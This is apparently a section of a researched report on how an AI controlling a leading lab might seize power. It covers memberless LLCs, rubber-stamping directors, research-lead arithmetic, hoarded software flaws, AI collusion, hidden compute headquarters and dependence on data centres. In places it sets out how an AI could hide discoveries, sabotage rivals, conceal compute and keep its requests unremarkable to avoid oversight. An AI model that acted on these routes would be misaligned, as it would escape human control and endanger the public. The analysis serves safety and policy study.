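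*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that at least three people with knowledge of the effort talked to Politico, that safety advocates attacked the bill as soon as they could read it, and that within four days the company had said it would rewrite part of it. A developer's lobbyists can get a draft into congressional offices, but the draft then has to survive scrutiny from rivals, staff and journalists, who judge it by its contents. An AI would have a better chance with an obscure technical clause that none of them cared about.

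### Could software run a company without people?

So far the AI has needed people to sign documents for it, but Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that American law may already allow a company with no people in it. His method uses a limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible kind of firm whose owners are called members. Someone sets up an LLC as its only member and writes an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides. The founder then resigns, and the company can still own property and make contracts.

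Under a model law that a number of states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern argues that the founder can still avoid this by overriding the rule in the operating agreement, because it is not on the law's list of rules that an operating agreement may not change.

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written about AI, thinks this misreads the law. Legislators wrote these statutes for companies with members, and he doubts that a court would enforce an agreement designed to leave a company with none. Delaware's LLC law is also stricter, because a company dissolves when its last member leaves unless somebody steps in to continue it. Bayern has suggested getting around that by having two LLCs own each other, so that neither ever lacks a member.

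Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, accepted Bayern's argument and found it alarming. He expected AI-controlled companies to be most successful at crime, because there would be nobody to imprison. He also pointed out that American states often don't know who controls the companies they register.

None of this would let a program sit on a developer's board. Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware corporations, and Delaware requires every director to be human. The LLC would be more useful for holding property that the AI wanted to keep if it lost control of the developer.

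An AI-controlled company's bank would be the most likely to notice that no person runs it. When a company opens an account, American banks must normally record the name of at least one individual who controls it. A company without people would have to hire someone for that role or lie to the bank, and either way a person would then know something about the company. It could try to use only cryptocurrency, but most landowners and power companies want ordinary money.

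### When people sign whatever the AI proposes

An AI that controls a developer has little need for Bayern's method, because the company already has directors and managers who can sign whatever the AI needs signed. If they approve everything the AI proposes, the rule that directors must be human does little to limit what the AI can do from day to day.

The law expects directors to think before they approve a decision. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors personally liable for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting and a 20-minute presentation. But the next year Delaware allowed companies to exempt directors from paying damages for mere carelessness, and most large companies did so. A director who reads an excellent 50-page memo from an AI and asks the AI several questions would also look far more careful than the directors in that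 case.

The human signature matters more when something has gone wrong. A court can question the people who signed, read their email and send them to prison for fraud. They therefore have a personal reason to refuse a strange request, which the AI's copies lack. An AI would have to keep its requests ordinary enough that nobody worried about signing, which would rule out some of the most useful ones, such as giving a valuable site to an unknown company.

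Creditors and shareholders are the most likely to challenge a carelessly signed deal, because they stand to lose money on it. But they usually find out after it is signed, and they may never object if it makes a profit.

### The company that governed Bengal

The English East India Company is the one very large historical example of a company that came to rule a country. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. For most of the next 150 years, it traded from fortified ports with the permission of local rulers.

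In 1757 the Company's army of about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, although his army was many times larger. The Company had made a secret agreement with one of his commanders, Mir Jafar, who held back his troops and got the throne. Bengal's leading bankers supported the plot. The British state also helped. A Royal Navy squadron had helped the Company recapture Calcutta earlier that year, and a regiment of the regular army fought at Plassey.

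Eight years later the Mughal emperor, whose forces the Company had also beaten, granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. The Company used the taxes to pay for more soldiers, who conquered more land to tax. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of around 200,000.

The East India Company also bought influence in London. In 1695 Parliament discovered that the Company had spent nearly £90,000 in one year on gifts to people in power. The money did not buy much security, and Parliament chartered a rival company in 1698.

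Creditors were the first people in Britain to gain real power over the East India Company. In 1772 the Company could not pay its debts, and when the Bank of England would not lend it all it wanted, it turned to the government. The government lent it £1.4 million, and Parliament took the opportunity to pass a law regulating how the Company governed. News of a terrible famine in Bengal had already turned much of the public against the Company. Parliament put the Company's political decisions under a board of ministers in 1784 and ended its remaining trade monopolies in 1813 and 1833. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over the government of India.

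The example supports the argument about AI in one important way, by showing that a firm can gain territory with a small force if local allies expect to profit from its victory. Shulman imagined something similar in his comparison with the Aztecs. The example also shows how slowly a state can act. Parliament began to regulate the Company's rule 16 years after Plassey and took a century to end it, although nobody had hidden the conquest.

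In other ways the comparison is unfavourable to an AI. The Company had a royal charter, the right to keep an army and the support of the world's strongest navy, and no AI developer has anything similar. It won its victories in places that letters from London took about six months to reach, whereas American police could reach many of a developer's offices and data centres the same day. Most importantly, the Company never came close to overpowering Britain, and Parliament could take it over because Britain did not depend on the Company's army to defend itself.

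In *Could a company overpower nations?*, an essay on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra argues that a state could come to depend on one developer's AI for its defence. She compares AI to the cars that police need to catch criminals who have cars. If only AI can find the weaknesses that other AI exploits, or stop fraud and drones controlled by AI, governments will have to use it. If one company's AI is far better than any other, they will have to use that company's. The company could then build loyalty to itself into the model, or keep its best model for itself and use it to develop weapons.

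Her argument rests on the company having a lead in capability, and doesn't require it to have a lot of money or a friendly Congress. Without that lead, a government could buy its protection from another supplier. With it, officials would probably notice that they depended on the company, as the Pentagon did with Claude, but could do little about it because no other supplier would be as good.

Cotra suggests two rules. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally, and train their models to obey the law rather than the company. A third party would need to check compliance with both rules. The rules would work better against an ambitious chief executive than against a misaligned AI. The first would distribute copies of that AI widely, and the second assumes that developers can reliably train a model to have the goals they intend.

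## Would a research lead be enough to overpower rivals?

Cotra's argument and the faster routes to takeover both depend on one developer having much better AI than anyone else. An AI that attacks banks, armies or security teams has to beat any AI those targets have bought from its developer's rivals. Whether it could succeed therefore depends largely on how far ahead its developer could get and what the developer could do with that lead.

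### How large a lead would be decisive?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a project as having a "decisive strategic advantage" if its technology and other strengths would let it dominate the whole world. The project would have to be able to overpower all its rivals together, including governments. A company could have by far the best AI in the world and still fall well short of this standard.

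Bostrom thought the leader's chances of overpowering rivals depended mostly on how long AI took to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In past technology races, the runner-up was usually some months or years behind, so if the transition took a few days, the leader would probably finish before anyone else had started. If it took decades, many projects would go through it at the same time. If it took months or years, either outcome would be possible.

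Even a monopoly on a powerful weapon has not always been decisive. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but the Soviet Union still blockaded West Berlin in 1948 and later built its own bomb. One reason was that the United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948. Its leaders also had moral objections and could not be sure of winning another war. Bostrom thinks such doubts might hold back an AI less, but an AI that designed a powerful weapon would still need factories to build it.

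### Yudkowsky and Hanson

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on a blog they both wrote for whether one AI project could outpace the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought that even a small team might. He argued that an AI that was good at designing AI would improve itself, that the improved version would be better still at it, and that the process might take weeks or even hours. He pointed out that human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and built on much the same plan, yet humans can do vastly more. He concluded that a few insights might make an enormous difference to an AI.

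Hanson thought machine intelligence might make the world economy grow many times faster than before, as farming and industry each had. But he expected most of the world to speed up together. Farmers and manufacturers copied one another, traded and stole ideas, so no single village or factory took over the world. He also thought progress came mainly from many small improvements, which no one team could make alone.

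Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson described today's AI companies very well. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, which doesn't fit Yudkowsky's picture of a small team. But one general method has produced models that can write software, prove theorems and draft contracts, which fits Yudkowsky's view better than Hanson's. Their disagreement now comes down to whether AI helps the leader make discoveries faster than those discoveries reach everyone else.

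### The feedback from AI research to better AI

A developer's agents find better algorithms, which let the same chips run more or smarter agents, which then find still better algorithms. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether this feedback could keep accelerating without new chips.

The answer depends on a number they call *r*. If researchers double the total effort they have ever put into AI software, *r* is the number of times the software's efficiency doubles as a result. Suppose that AI does all the research, so that doubling the efficiency also doubles the research workforce. Then:

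time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

If *r* is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the one before. With *r* at 1.2, each takes 11% less time, so if the first took six months, five would take 24 months, compared with 30 at a steady pace. An "explosion" in this sense can therefore be fairly gentle, at least at first. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, because good ideas become scarce faster than the workforce grows. With *r* at 0.8 and the same six-month start, five doublings would take nearly 44 months.

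In 2024, Epoch AI's researchers tried to estimate *r* from the history of several kinds of software. Some of their estimates were above 1 and others below it, including about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Davidson and Tom Houlden later estimated a roughly 60% chance that full automation would squeeze more than three years of AI progress into one, and a roughly 20% chance that it would squeeze in more than ten. They chose many of the inputs by judgement, so these percentages are best read as informed guesses.

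Research needs chips as well as a workforce, because ideas have to be tested and the tests run on chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only a small part of this went to the final training runs for the models it released. Pistillo and colleagues cite leading researchers who think that a company with all the world's most brilliant people but 100 times less compute would probably make less progress than AI companies do today.

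Economists have tried, without much success, to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four developers in 2025 and got opposite answers from two reasonable methods. Researchers were a good substitute for compute under one method and hardly a substitute at all under the other. If the second result is right, a developer with millions of agents would soon have far more experiments than it had the compute to run.

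Research could also run out of improvements to find. *AI 2027* gives the example of an AI that speeds up research 100 times. If ordinary research would have reached its limits in five to ten years, the AI would reach them in 18 to 37 days, and progress would then stop. Rivals could then catch up, but only if the leader did not use its advantage in the months that took.

### What is a three-month lead worth?

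Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival when AI starts to speed up its research. The table gives the developer's lead a year later, measured in months of progress at the old pace.

| When the rival speeds up | Leader works at double speed | Leader works at ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 15 months | 111 months |
| Three months after the leader | 6 months | 30 months |
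| On the same day as the leader | 3 months | 3 months |

The middle row describes a rival that follows the same path three months behind the leader and gets the same boost when it reaches the same point. Because the leader has worked at the higher speed for those three months, the gap in ability grows to six months of ordinary progress if the boost is twofold, or thirty if it is tenfold. Thirty months before December 2026, the best public models were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and few people trusted an agent with anything important.

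If the rival speeds up on the same day, the lead in ability stays the same but the lead in time shrinks. At ten times the speed, the rival needs only about nine days to reach the point where the leader is now. Both could speed up together if they used similar tools, or if the leader sold its best model and the rival's researchers bought it. A leader that kept its best model to itself would be closer to the middle row. In the top row, the rival never gets useful AI researchers. It is hard to imagine that lasting long unless the rival runs out of chips or money.

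Whether any of these leads would be decisive also depends on who owns the chips. Suppose the leader has a fifth of the world's AI compute. The others together have four times as much, so the leader's software must be four times as efficient just to run as many equally good agents as they can. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a fourfold gain in efficiency takes 16 months of ordinary progress. A lead worth six months gives the leader only 1.7 times the efficiency, but a lead worth 30 months gives it about 13 times.

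The calculation is crude. Efficiency may be improving faster than it was in 2024, and the rivals might never pool their chips. Some abilities also depend more on how clever the best agent is than on how many agents there are. But the calculation suggests that doubling the speed of research would not make a three-month lead decisive, while a tenfold increase might.

### How much has research sped up?

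METR's November assessment, which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, is the best public evidence so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many tests have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup.

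When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. The tests are also getting too easy for the newest models, and METR is unsure how well the scores reflect real-world work.

A doubling may not sound like much, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it takes a huge amount of extra labour. (She works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Models improve partly because developers train them with more compute, and that part has not sped up. To double the overall pace, progress in algorithms would have to go perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for their experiments. If labour and experiments are equally important, then:

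speed of progress in algorithms ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments)

With the same compute, tripling the speed takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. Cotra raises this to about ten times because the company has used up the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from the company's internal models, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's figure. She warns in her subtitle that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

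Other estimates are lower. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were each adding eight times as much code a day as in earlier years. Kwa (2026) concludes from this that AI had at least doubled each researcher's output, though he notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that even a fourfold gain was very unlikely.

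The sceptics have had to revise their views more than the believers, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) Mowshowitz emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. He also regrets that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which makes this finding the hardest for anyone else to check.

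Less alarmingly, Cotra's formula also implies that a big advantage in AI labour produces a smaller advantage in algorithmic progress. A rival with the same compute but only a tenth of the leader's effective labour would still make about a third as much progress, because √0.1 is about 0.32. If it also had ten times the leader's compute for experiments, it would keep up completely. A rich rival can therefore make up for some of its disadvantage in labour by buying more compute.

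Google stayed among the leading developers, and it may have done so without a large speed-up from AI. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI had taken over some parts of the work, but people were still involved. The company credited the model's unusually good scores to more compute and investment in its organisation. Then Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, said in an interview published on 29 November that AI helping to build its successors had been a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Either things changed quickly that autumn, or the report's "significant" and Kavukcuoglu's "major" refer to different sizes of effect. In both cases, Google reported much less of a speed-up than METR found at Anthropic.

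### How close are the rivals?

If Anthropic had worked at double speed for a year while OpenAI kept its old pace, Anthropic would have gained 12 months on OpenAI. Their public models show no such gap. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on its index of benchmarks, though Claude did better on tasks taken from Epoch's own work. So OpenAI has probably sped up too, unless Anthropic began the year well behind or has a much better model it hasn't released.

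The last possibility is hard to rule out, because internal models can jump ahead suddenly. *Over eight months of progress in two* examines Anthropic's scores for Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, and Mythos Preview, released on 7 April. The score rose by about eight points in those two months, a gain that had previously taken about six months. A jump like that adds about four months to a lead. But this one may have been a one-off, in which case a rival's next model could cancel the added lead.

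Methods spread quickly as well. OpenAI released the first major reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released a comparable model in January 2025 and published its weights and training method. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, reasoning models have improved two to three times as fast as other models and seem to explain most of the recent acceleration. OpenAI therefore had what seems to be the most important recent advance to itself for about four months, roughly as Hanson would have predicted.

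Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are also close behind. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. In late 2026 the best of them, which are Chinese, were still some months behind. An AI in control of the leading developer could not switch off or change these models, because thousands of people have their own copies.

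Anthropic seems to believe that its methods are valuable and that others could use them. METR reports that the company's redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged* reports the company's view that if one developer stopped, only the leader would change. But Pistillo and colleagues quote an industry prediction that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". Both could be right if developers are close together now and the gap opens once agents do nearly all the research.

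An AI that controlled the leader could try to widen the gap by keeping its discoveries secret, or by breaking into rivals' computers and sabotaging their training runs. It would also have to protect its own weights from theft. In *AI 2027*, if Chinese spies stole OpenBrain's model in early 2026, they could raise their country's research speed by nearly half. Such a theft would erase a lead in a day, even one that had taken months to build.

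### Finding flaws that nobody else can find

A lead in test scores gives an AI developer power over others only if it provides something they can't match or resist, such as a weapon, a great deal of money or access to their computers. Two cases from 2026 concern access to computers.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, was 27 years old. The company withheld the model from the public and gave access to around 50 organisations, including its rivals Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their software first.

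An AI in control of Anthropic could instead have told nobody about the model and kept the flaws to use later. For a while it might have been able to enter almost any computer connected to the internet. But it would not have been alone for long. By July, OpenAI's unreleased models were good enough at hacking to take over parts of Hugging Face's systems.

A secret stock of security flaws loses its value as other people find and fix them. Suppose the AI has 1,000 flaws, and rivals' models find half of the remaining ones every three months. After a year, it has about 60 left. That is still plenty for breaking into one company, but much less useful for controlling the world's computers at once. The AI could keep looking for new flaws, so its advantage depends on whether it finds them faster than everyone else does.

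Repairs take time, however. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired. People have to write each repair, test it and persuade users to install it. A three-month lead over other developers could therefore give an AI much longer than three months of access, because hospitals and power companies that are slow to install repairs could remain vulnerable after other developers catch up.

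In the second, more extreme case, three US agencies announced on 2 December that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the agencies found no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency, one of the three, called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice the same day. Reuters could not reconcile the two statements. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which such conflicting warnings rattled the markets.

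Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government and agreed with it on what to make public. They have not disclosed the algorithms, their methods or the dates of discovery. The newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, do not have these weaknesses.

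Anyone who could break widely used encryption might read private messages or forge the digital signatures computers use to check that an update is genuine. What an attacker could do in this case depends on which algorithms are affected. The companies consider the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public, so exploiting them may be difficult or expensive.

The case is useful evidence about the gap between developers because it concerns models that the public has never seen. Two companies made the same kind of discovery "in recent months", which suggests that their internal models are close too. But outsiders cannot tell whether the discoveries were days or months apart, and the companies may not have found the same weaknesses. Anthropic also warns in the statement that "American labs are not the only research labs", so somebody else may have found them.

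A second company that makes the same discovery helps only if it tells people. If an AI had controlled one of the two companies, it would presumably have kept quiet, but the other company would still have reported its discovery and set off the same move to safer encryption. The government would not have learned that the AI-controlled company already knew. The danger would also have continued while organisations changed their systems. Most will take longer than Anthropic and OpenAI, which are treating the matter as urgent but do not expect to finish until the first half of 2027, though their critical systems should be ready earlier.

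An older example of a secret lead comes from code-breaking. In 1974, IBM researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attacking ciphers, and found that the National Security Agency already knew about it. They kept it secret at the agency's request until academics rediscovered it around 1990. The agency had a lead of about 15 years in this technique and a very large budget. It surely learned some things it would otherwise have missed, but it did not come close to overpowering America's rivals. Such secret knowledge loses much of its value if its owner uses it too openly, because the victims change their codes.

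### Would other AIs take the other side?

The usual objection to the idea that one company's AI could take over is that other AIs would balance it. If the leader's agents look for flaws in banks' software, the banks can use another company's agents to look for them first. If the leader's AI designs a weapon, governments can use the second-best AI to design a defence. The leader would need to outmatch all its opponents at once, and they would have most of the world's chips, money and soldiers.

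Karnofsky considers this objection in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* and calls it a reasonable response to many horror stories about new military technology. He replies that the AIs might side with one another. If they all have goals that differ from people's and are willing to cooperate, he thinks the contest is between AIs and humans, and the number of companies that built them matters little.

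This reply is sound if nearly all the leading models are misaligned. How likely that is depends on whether they fail for the same reasons. Suppose there are four developers, each with a 30% chance of producing a misaligned model. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four models are misaligned is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. If all the failures would come from a single fault in shared training methods, the chance is 30%. Developers hire from one another and use similar methods, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between.

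Misaligned models would not necessarily be allies. Two AIs with different goals would each gain something from the other's defeat, and the weaker one might do better by warning its owners in exchange for better treatment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated readily, but they all belonged to one developer and shared a task. Nobody has yet seen models from rival companies conspire on a similar scale.

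The balance could also fail even if the rivals' models are loyal. A rival's AI can resist the leader only where people have given it access and acted on what it found. If defenders need several meetings to approve a repair, an attacker that needs only an hour can succeed before the repair is installed, however good the defenders' model is.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that this slowness makes a takeover less likely. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish an AI's capability from its power to change the world around it. They think institutions adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and would give an AI important jobs only after it had proved itself in minor ones. A developer could therefore be far ahead in research and have little more power than before.

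They do not want to rely on keeping advanced AI in a few hands, because they worry that this would create single points of failure. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage no matter who has the technology. One of their examples is earlier tools that found software flaws automatically. Those tools also alarmed people, but defenders gained more from them than attackers did, because a company can run them on its own software before releasing it.

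Anthropic followed the same logic with Project Glasswing, its restricted release of Mythos Preview, although it did so by limiting access to the model for a time. The weakness in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that slow adoption affects defenders too. A hospital that takes three years to start using AI in patient care may also take three years to replace its encryption, while an AI that breaks in does not have to wait for the hospital to adopt anything.

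Vitalik Buterin is more optimistic about the long run. In his response to *AI 2027*, he argues that people with the second-strongest AI could defend themselves against biological attack, and he also expects computer security to eventually favour the defender. A software developer could have a great many AI bug-finders search a program before releasing it, leaving little for an attacker to find. He concludes that people should be less eager to help one well-meaning leader race ahead and should put more effort into spreading defensive technology.

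The cryptography case fits part of Buterin's argument poorly. A program can follow its design perfectly and still be insecure if the mathematics behind the design is weak, and searching the code will not reveal that. But the case supports his larger point, because defenders did not need to match the leader's discovery. Cryptographers had already spent years developing replacement standards in case somebody built a powerful quantum computer, and those standards were also useful against a threat that came from AI.

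## How long would AI in data centres depend on people?

An AI with a long research lead would still run on machines that people power, cool and repair. If people stopped working, a data centre would run out of electricity within days, but it could do without new chips for years. To stop depending on people, the AI would have to replace all the workers it relies on, including those, such as chipmakers, whose absence would matter only much later.

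| What a data centre needs | How long it could run without it | Who supplies it | How concentrated the supply is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Minutes on batteries, often a day or two on diesel | A local utility, or turbines on site that burn piped gas | One or two sources for each site; three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines |
| Cooling | Minutes | Staff who run the pumps and chillers, often with a local water company | Many equipment makers, but usually one water supply for each site |
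| Repair and spare parts | Weeks to months before serious losses | Technicians, server makers and chip designers | Nvidia designs most AI chips; three companies make nearly all their high-speed memory |
| New chips | Years | Chip factories and the companies that equip them | TSMC makes most advanced chips; only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print their finest patterns |

### Electricity and cooling

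Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing equipment at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee can draw 946 megawatts, while the city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. A site that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has overtaken it with about 1,037 megawatts, though Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity. Cooling and other overheads add 20% to 40% to the power draw at peak.

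Data centres usually have batteries that last a few minutes, and many have diesel generators with fuel for another day or two. Diesel would not keep a site this large running much longer. A generator burns roughly 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, so supplying 946 megawatts would take about 255,000 litres an hour, or seven or eight full road tankers, each with a driver. Gas turbines would not need tankers, but their gas comes through a pipeline that other people operate.

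Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, and closely packed chips overheat within minutes if the pumps stop. Cooling rarely fails when staff are on hand. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) list 678 unexpected interruptions to a training job that Meta ran on about 32,000 chips, and cooling problems caused only two of them.

According to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), the largest campuses proposed in 2025 would need several gigawatts each, and their developers intend to build and run power plants that don't connect to the grid. An AI in control of such a campus would not need a utility's cooperation, but it would still need fuel, a crew for the plant and spare turbine parts, which come mostly from GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi.

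### Repairs

In 2024 Meta reported that training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about eight times a day. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), which cites these figures, attributes 78% of the interruptions to hardware failures. At the same rate per chip, a million chips would have about 475 interruptions a day. A million chips would fill perhaps one and a half to two sites the size of Colossus 2.

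That figure is old, and Meta's newer figures fall on either side of it. In the 32,000-chip job, Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. At that rate, a million chips, with eight to a server, would have about 290 interruptions a day. But they also estimate that a job on 100,000 chips would have a failure every 18 minutes, or 800 a day for a million chips.

Many of these failures don't need a technician. *Leto* (2026) reports that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, fixed 22.7% of failures across 19 large training jobs by restarting on the same hardware. In a separate study of 256 chips, the share was 73%. Meta's software also finds many faulty servers and removes them from the job automatically. If half of the 475 failures needed a two-hour visit, they would occupy about 60 technicians working eight-hour shifts. Other faults require more diagnosis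 than physical repair. Meta's engineers spent up to several days tracing errors that had silently corrupted calculations, and all 37 interruptions of this kind came from seven servers. An AI could probably do most of that diagnosis itself.

Failures also disrupt training much more than they disrupt agents that are already running. Training normally needs every chip at once, so at 100,000 chips Meta would lose ten minutes out of every 18 to restarts. Salpekar and colleagues developed a method that lets most of the chips keep training after a failure, which raises the share of useful time from 44% to 80%. When a developer is only running agents, a broken chip stops only the copies that depend on it.

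Without repairs, a data centre would lose machines gradually before it stopped. IBM found that 2% to 5% of its hardware failed each month, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), and many of these failures needed repair by the manufacturer. At those rates, between 54% and 78% of the machines would still work after a year, and between 5% and 30% after five years. These estimates are optimistic, because one broken pump or electrical transformer can stop thousands of working chips, and a large transformer can take years to replace.

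So an AI would need surprisingly few people inside the building. It would need far more people to make the parts they install.

### New chips

An AI could keep its existing chips running and buy no more, but it would soon fall behind. Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity in general grows 2.6-fold a year. If the AI started with a fifth of the world's AI compute and everyone else's grew at that rate, its share would fall to about 9% after one year and less than 4% after two.

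Building its own chip factories would take much longer than that. TSMC, which earned about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in late 2025, began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024. It already knew how to make the chips and could buy the machines from ASML and its other usual suppliers.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how hard it would be for an AI to run such a factory. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down.

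Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by reading and experimenting. Also, the experts in Lee's example disappear without warning, whereas an AI in control of a popular assistant could answer their questions about faulty machines for years and learn a lot from those questions. But workers may not be able to put everything they know into words, so the AI would probably still have to make some expensive mistakes.

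### Could an AI turn on people it still needed?

One objection to the takeover argument is that an AI that depends on people would endanger itself by attacking them. If it killed or even badly frightened the people who run power stations, the grid would probably fail within days. A war would also interrupt the trade that brings spare parts. On this view, an AI would have to automate much of the economy before attacking, which would give people years to notice.

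This is a good objection to stories in which an AI suddenly kills everyone, but it is weaker against a takeover that leaves people at work. Someone who operates a gas pipeline has no reason to ask what a data centre is computing. Workers who did find out might stay for the money or out of fear. Cotra thinks an AI could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while people still did key physical tasks. Human dictators keep control even though they depend on other people to run power stations.

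Lee, who is much more sceptical about robots, accepts part of this. He thinks an AI could in theory run a society of people who wore cameras and earpieces and did exactly what it told them, and that this could happen at least a decade before robots could replace them cheaply. He hopes people would refuse. The AI's dependence on people would therefore protect their lives better than their power.

While AI in data centres depended on human workers, they would have something to bargain with. Any who kept working because they didn't know the AI had taken control might stop when they found out. Not everyone would have to join in, since a data centre would lose power if the operators of the one large plant supplying it walked out. To pay workers, the AI would also need banks, shops and a currency they trusted, so it would have to keep much of the ordinary economy going.

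In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky suggests that an AI could guard against shutdown with an "AI headquarters", which human allies might hold on its behalf. The headquarters could go underground or split into several. It could also build up enough weapons and allies that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they now hesitate to attack many fairly small countries. Governments might see that it was gathering resources and breaking laws without realising how dangerous it was.

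A large headquarters would be hard to keep secret. On Karnofsky's figures, a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second could run ten copies of the AI, so a million copies would need 100,000 chips and roughly 140 megawatts. Putting the chips underground would hide the building, but not the power lines or the heat. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to look for sites above about 100 megawatts, and says that smaller ones are harder to find. A thousand copies would need only 100 chips and about as much electricity as 100 American homes. An AI could probably hide those chips in an office building, but a thousand copies would be far too few to form an army.

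A headquarters would still depend on people. Its allies would have to buy fuel and replacement chips, and a government afraid to bomb the headquarters could stop the deliveries instead.

### Could robots take over the work?

An AI would no longer need these allies if robots could do all the physical work, including building more robots. In *AI 2027*, the zones where robots are built make a million of them a month by the end of 2028. Without trade, the zones' economy would double in about a year, compared with roughly 20 years for the human economy, and trading with people makes it grow even faster. *AI 2027* bases the one-year estimate partly on the fact that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year.

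The comparison shows that factories can process material quickly, but a car factory can't make another car factory. It buys its presses, robot arms and computer chips from other companies, which have suppliers of their own. To double by itself, the robot economy would have to copy all of those companies as well.

Forethought's *The industrial explosion* also estimates that robot factories would take about a year to copy themselves. In its scenario, AI first directs human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the robot factories begin to copy themselves. The essay estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. Eventually, tiny machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

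If the early doublings take a year each and the same pattern continues, growth would become infinitely fast after two to ten years. That is impossible, so some physical limit would have to slow it down first. One reader of the essay suggested that the limit could be energy, because a factory that runs on solar panels has to wait for them to generate enough energy to make the next set. With today's panels, that takes at least several months.

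Robots in 2026 are a long way from this. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reports that Counterpoint Research counted 16,000 humanoid robots shipped in the third quarter and more than 38,000 so far this year. Theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth.

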